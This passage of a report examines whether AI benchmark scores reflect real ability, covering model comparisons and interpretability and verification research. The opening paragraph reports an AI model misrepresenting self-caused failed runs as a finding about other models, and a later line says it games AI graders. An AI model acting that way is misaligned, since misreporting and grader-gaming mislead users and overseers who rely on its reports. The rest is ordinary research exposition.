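The earlier round helps interpret a score of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The result could be unusable even if much of the work was sound. Hong and colleagues say that a person who submitted any of this work would have had to revise it or start again.

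Overfitting is one possible reason for the 17-point difference. OpenAI's training may have raised Astra's benchmark scores more than it improved the model's work. Some evidence supports this. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. Their successors each gained at least five points on the index, but only Fable's score on the tasks rose. Thezvi also complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

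Models that tie on an index can also have different strengths. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee split Epoch's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but it was three points behind in software engineering. If the newer pair differ in a similar way, tasks with little mathematics and a lot of building and design would favour Fable even if neither model had overfitted.

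Astra came first on other tests of professional work, which fits this explanation better than a general failure outside benchmarks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra above all other models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but judged it bad at software engineering. OpenAI reported that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on another such test, Agents' Last Exam, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That comparison is slightly uneven because Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers only 113.

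Chance could also account for part of the difference. If the gap between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points. A 17-point average gap would be a little over twice that, which would suggest a real difference but not establish its size.

Results also depend on how the work is graded. Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that need judgement. A model can be weak at judgement because few benchmarks measure it, even if the model hasn't overfitted. Human graders also notice things that an automatic grader may miss. In one freelance project described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom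 and a picture of it. The picture looked good, but an image generator had made it, and the 3D model was crude and had no surface textures.

The 17-point gap alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because differences in the models' strengths and in what the tests measure could also produce it. New tasks of the kinds the index already covers would be a better test. If GPT-6.2 Astra falls behind Fable 5.2 on those, its benchmark scores are probably inflated. If the two models still tie, that suggests Epoch's own tasks require something the index doesn't measure.

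## Inspecting the program instead of its outputs

A test score can show that a program gave the right answers, and reading the program's code can often show why. The AI judges read agents' programs to find special cases that no hidden test reaches. A full explanation of why a program works also covers inputs that nobody has run.

### A proof for a short loop

This function returns the largest number in a list:

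```
def largest(x):
    m = x[0]
    for i in range(1, len(x)):
        if x[i] > m: m = x[i]
    return m
```

Lists can have any length, so no finite set of tests covers them all. A proof by induction does. It shows that at the start of every round of the loop, `m` is the largest of the first i numbers:

1. In the first round, i is 1 and `m` is the first number, so the claim holds.
2. If the claim holds at the start of a round, the round compares `m` with the next number and keeps the larger. The claim therefore holds at the start of the next round too.
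3. The loop ends after the last number, when `m` is the largest of the whole list.

A verifier like those used in counterexample-guided synthesis can check each step automatically, but a person or another tool usually has to find the claim first.

The proof assumes that the list contains at least one number, since the function crashes on an empty list. It also assumes that any two of the numbers can be compared. Python's special value "not a number" violates this second assumption, because every greater-than comparison with it is false. The function returns this value if it comes first in the list and ignores it otherwise.

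The specification must also match what the user meant, unlike the sorting tests that accepted an empty list. If a specification for finding the largest number in a list required only that no number in the list exceed the output, a function that always returns infinity would satisfy it.

### Neural programs that call themselves

A neural network's behaviour comes from thousands to billions of parameters, and usually nothing in them corresponds to an iteration of a loop. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) trained networks that did have such a structure.

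They used an existing design in which a network acts as a controller. At each step, the network reads a few cells of a scratch pad and chooses which subprogram to run next, such as one that writes a digit or moves to the next column. The network was trained on complete records of the steps a correct program takes.

In the original version, the controller adds two numbers by looping over the columns, and it keeps an internal memory from one column to the next. After a thousand columns, that memory may be in a state that no shorter sum produces, so correct answers to shorter sums don't prove that the controller will get longer ones right.

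Cai and colleagues changed the training records to make the addition program recursive, so that it deals with one column and then calls itself to do the rest. Each call starts with a blank memory, runs for a fixed number of steps and depends on only two neighbouring columns. Only a finite number of different situations can therefore arise in a call, and 20,181 sums are enough to produce them all. This count assumes two numbers of equal length without leading zeros, and more sums are needed without those assumptions. If the network takes the right steps in every situation, it adds numbers of any length correctly, by the same kind of induction as in the proof for `largest`.

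| Task | Training records | Version without recursion | Cases that verify the recursive version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 200 | no errors up to 5,000 digits | 20,181 |
| Topological sort (ordering linked items) | 6 | no errors up to 120 items | 73 |
| Quicksort | 4 | 30% right on lists of 20 | 1 |
| Bubble sort | 3 | 7% right on lists of 8 | 1 |

The recursive versions passed all these checks. One list of ten numbers is enough for quicksort because the network receives only four yes-or-no facts at a time, such as whether one number is larger than another, and not the numbers themselves. Sorting that list produces every sequence of facts that can occur in a call.

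Both versions passed every test, so testing alone would have given no reason to prefer the recursive one, which is the only version with a proof.

Most networks can't be verified like this. Cai and colleagues already had a correct recursive algorithm, which they used to write the training records, and ordinary software handled the scratch pad and the calls. Each call also had few enough possible inputs to check, which wouldn't be true if the digits were handwritten images. A language model has no such resets, since each word it writes can depend on all the text before it. Even small design choices can make verification harder, as with an earlier version of the quicksort program that generalised just as well but was much harder to verify.

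### A network that adds by rotation

For networks without a convenient structure, researchers try to work out the network's method from its parameters and internal activity. This is called mechanistic interpretability.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where 50 + 80 = 17 because 130 − 113 = 17. They trained it on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs.

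The network turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with the trigonometric formulas for sums, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations. It then scores each possible answer c to a + b using

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k sets how far each hour turns the dial. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With a single k, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network adds the scores for five values of k, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

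To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's calculation. The network's predictions got much worse when they deleted the part for any one of the five values, and slightly better when they deleted everything except those five parts.

They could also follow how the method developed during training. The network had memorised the training cases after about 1,400 passes through them. The rotation method formed over the next 8,000 passes, but the network still did badly on held-out cases. Training also penalised large parameters, which then removed the stored answers. Accuracy on held-out cases jumped to nearly 100% only at that point. For thousands of passes, the network therefore contained both a lookup table and most of a general method, but neither its training score nor its held-out score showed that the general method was there.

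Anyone can check whether this network is correct by running all 12,769 sums. The explanation is valuable because it shows that a network can be explained this way. Later work supports the explanation, with some variation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers had found different mechanisms depending on the type of network and the training settings, and proposes one algorithm that covers them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the rotations as established and studies how training produces them.

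### Heuristics in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, and the results for them are less clear-cut. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models on problems such as 226 − 68. For the main model, Llama 3 8B, all numbers and answers were at most 1,000. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a different problem to see which parts affected the answer.

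Most of the computation took place in about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the answers in that range. If another neuron raises the scores of answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get both increases, and further neurons can single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

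They matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. They also examined copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different points in training. The model built up its heuristics gradually and did not switch to a general method like the one in the modular addition network.

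Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that combines size with rotation, and they argue that the models add by combining rotations. The two accounts may partly overlap, because a rotation that repeats every ten numbers favours every answer with the right last digit, as a heuristic for last digits would.

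Work from 2026 tends to suggest that language models do arithmetic with heuristics. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises the research on these models as pointing to collections of heuristic neurons rather than one coherent algorithm. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model on arithmetic. They could read the last digit of each number being added from the model's internal activity, but could barely read the last digit of the sum. Improving how the model represented numbers did not stop its accuracy from collapsing on longer numbers.

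The question isn't settled, because Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of heuristic themselves, and they note that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the leading models of 2026 may also work differently.

### The map behind the taxi routes

Researchers who know what a model should have learned can test for it directly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each model had to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random ones. Both predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

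Vafa and colleagues then used two tests based on longer sequences of turns:

- Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, leave the taxi with the same options. After either route, the model should accept the same continuations.
- From two different intersections, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. The model should accept it only where it is legal.

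| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal next turn | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Score for treating the same place alike | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Score for telling different places apart | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes when detours replace 75% of turns | 0% | 51% |

To create the detours, the experimenters replaced the model's choice with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of turns this way reduced the first model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%.

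Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that the model's routes implied. For the model trained on random routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Random mistakes could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the reconstruction looked much more like Manhattan.

A simple game shows why next-step accuracy missed the problem. Two players may drop discs into any column that isn't full on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Because nearly all positions allow the same next moves, checking one move can't establish whether a program distinguishes them. Chow's method for testing automata avoids this by including sequences long enough to distinguish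 the states.

Similarly, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) sorted 4,516 Manhattan intersections by their legal turns and found only 104 groups. A model that could identify only the group of the taxi's current intersection could always make a legal turn and still be unable to navigate the city.

### A good map and a lost taxi

The tests by Vafa and colleagues use only outputs. Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the model trained on random routes and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the internal activity at least 90% of the time. The model also used this information. When they edited the activity to place the taxi next to its destination, the model chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

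The model erred because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and on long routes the signal for the true position can become weaker than the signal for another intersection. Routes in the original map test typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

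*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already repeated the taxi tests with routes no longer than those in training, so that poor long-range planning would not be mistaken for a faulty map.

The model was unreliable, as the output tests showed, but not for the reason inferred from them. The reason matters for repairing it, because a model with a good map needs practice at longer routes more than it needs to relearn the streets. For the models trained on shortest routes, however, inspection supports the original conclusion. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 13% of intersections in one of them and 17% in a variant trained on slightly altered routes.

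### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have been able to do this easily.

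The model's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted them and got a different nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems. In some of these formulas, the force did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Models trained on the board game Othello showed a related pattern. When a model had to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal next moves right. Its original training had required only the next moves.

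In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the coordinates were encoded. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols represented nearby values. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training data to stop errors from building up. Their model fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

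Both methods predict these orbits well because the simulation left out the pull between planets, which made each orbit an ellipse. A model that continues ellipses would make wrong predictions in a system where the planets noticeably disturb each other. Testing on held-out orbits from the same simulation could not reveal that such a model is a distribution-matched program.

### Turning explanations into guarantees

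A convincing explanation of a network can still be incomplete. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured how good an explanation is by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most attention. Each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it.

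| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the network's main parts separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is only approximate. A proof has to allow for the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't account for. These worst cases add up across the network, even if the real deviations are small and mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

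A few thousand random cases would also measure the accuracy of these networks more closely than the second proof does, though without certainty. For now, the proofs are more useful for checking explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies such proofs to networks that learn a family of tasks that includes modular addition. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy, which is strong evidence for the explanation. The study also found that earlier explanations did not fully account for the networks' behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method favours explanations that are both accurate and simple, since accuracy tightens the guarantee and simplicity shortens the proof.

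Explanations of language models are much further from supporting a guarantee. The parts that Nikankin and colleagues identified account for 96% of the main model's performance on arithmetic. The unexplained remainder could easily include a fault as rare as the Neural GPU's failure on 2 × 2 with leading zeros. The work is also slow. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual effort to explain one small network on one task, and they think larger models will require automated methods.

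### When a set of heuristics is a general solver

A single heuristic, like the one in `prime_heuristic`, fails on some inputs. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) likewise counts a cue as a heuristic only if it doesn't fully implement the correct rule. But several heuristics together can be correct on every input. For example, "divisible by 4" is a heuristic for leap years, and adding the rules for 100 and 400 gives the complete Gregorian rule. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics are enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game.

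A set of heuristics that is right on every input is a general solver, as is the complete table of medians. Even the column method in Levesque's pamphlet relies on a small table of memorised sums.

The column method works for numbers of any length, while a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with 40,150 + 17. The column method is also easier to prove correct, because someone can check each step separately. If the answer instead depends on the summed scores of thousands of overlapping heuristics, they have to prove that the right answer gets the highest total on every input.

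There are only about half a million additions with answers up to 1,000, and running them all is far easier than explaining the neurons in Llama 3 8B. The model still gets some arithmetic problems in this range wrong, so its heuristics are not a general solver even here.
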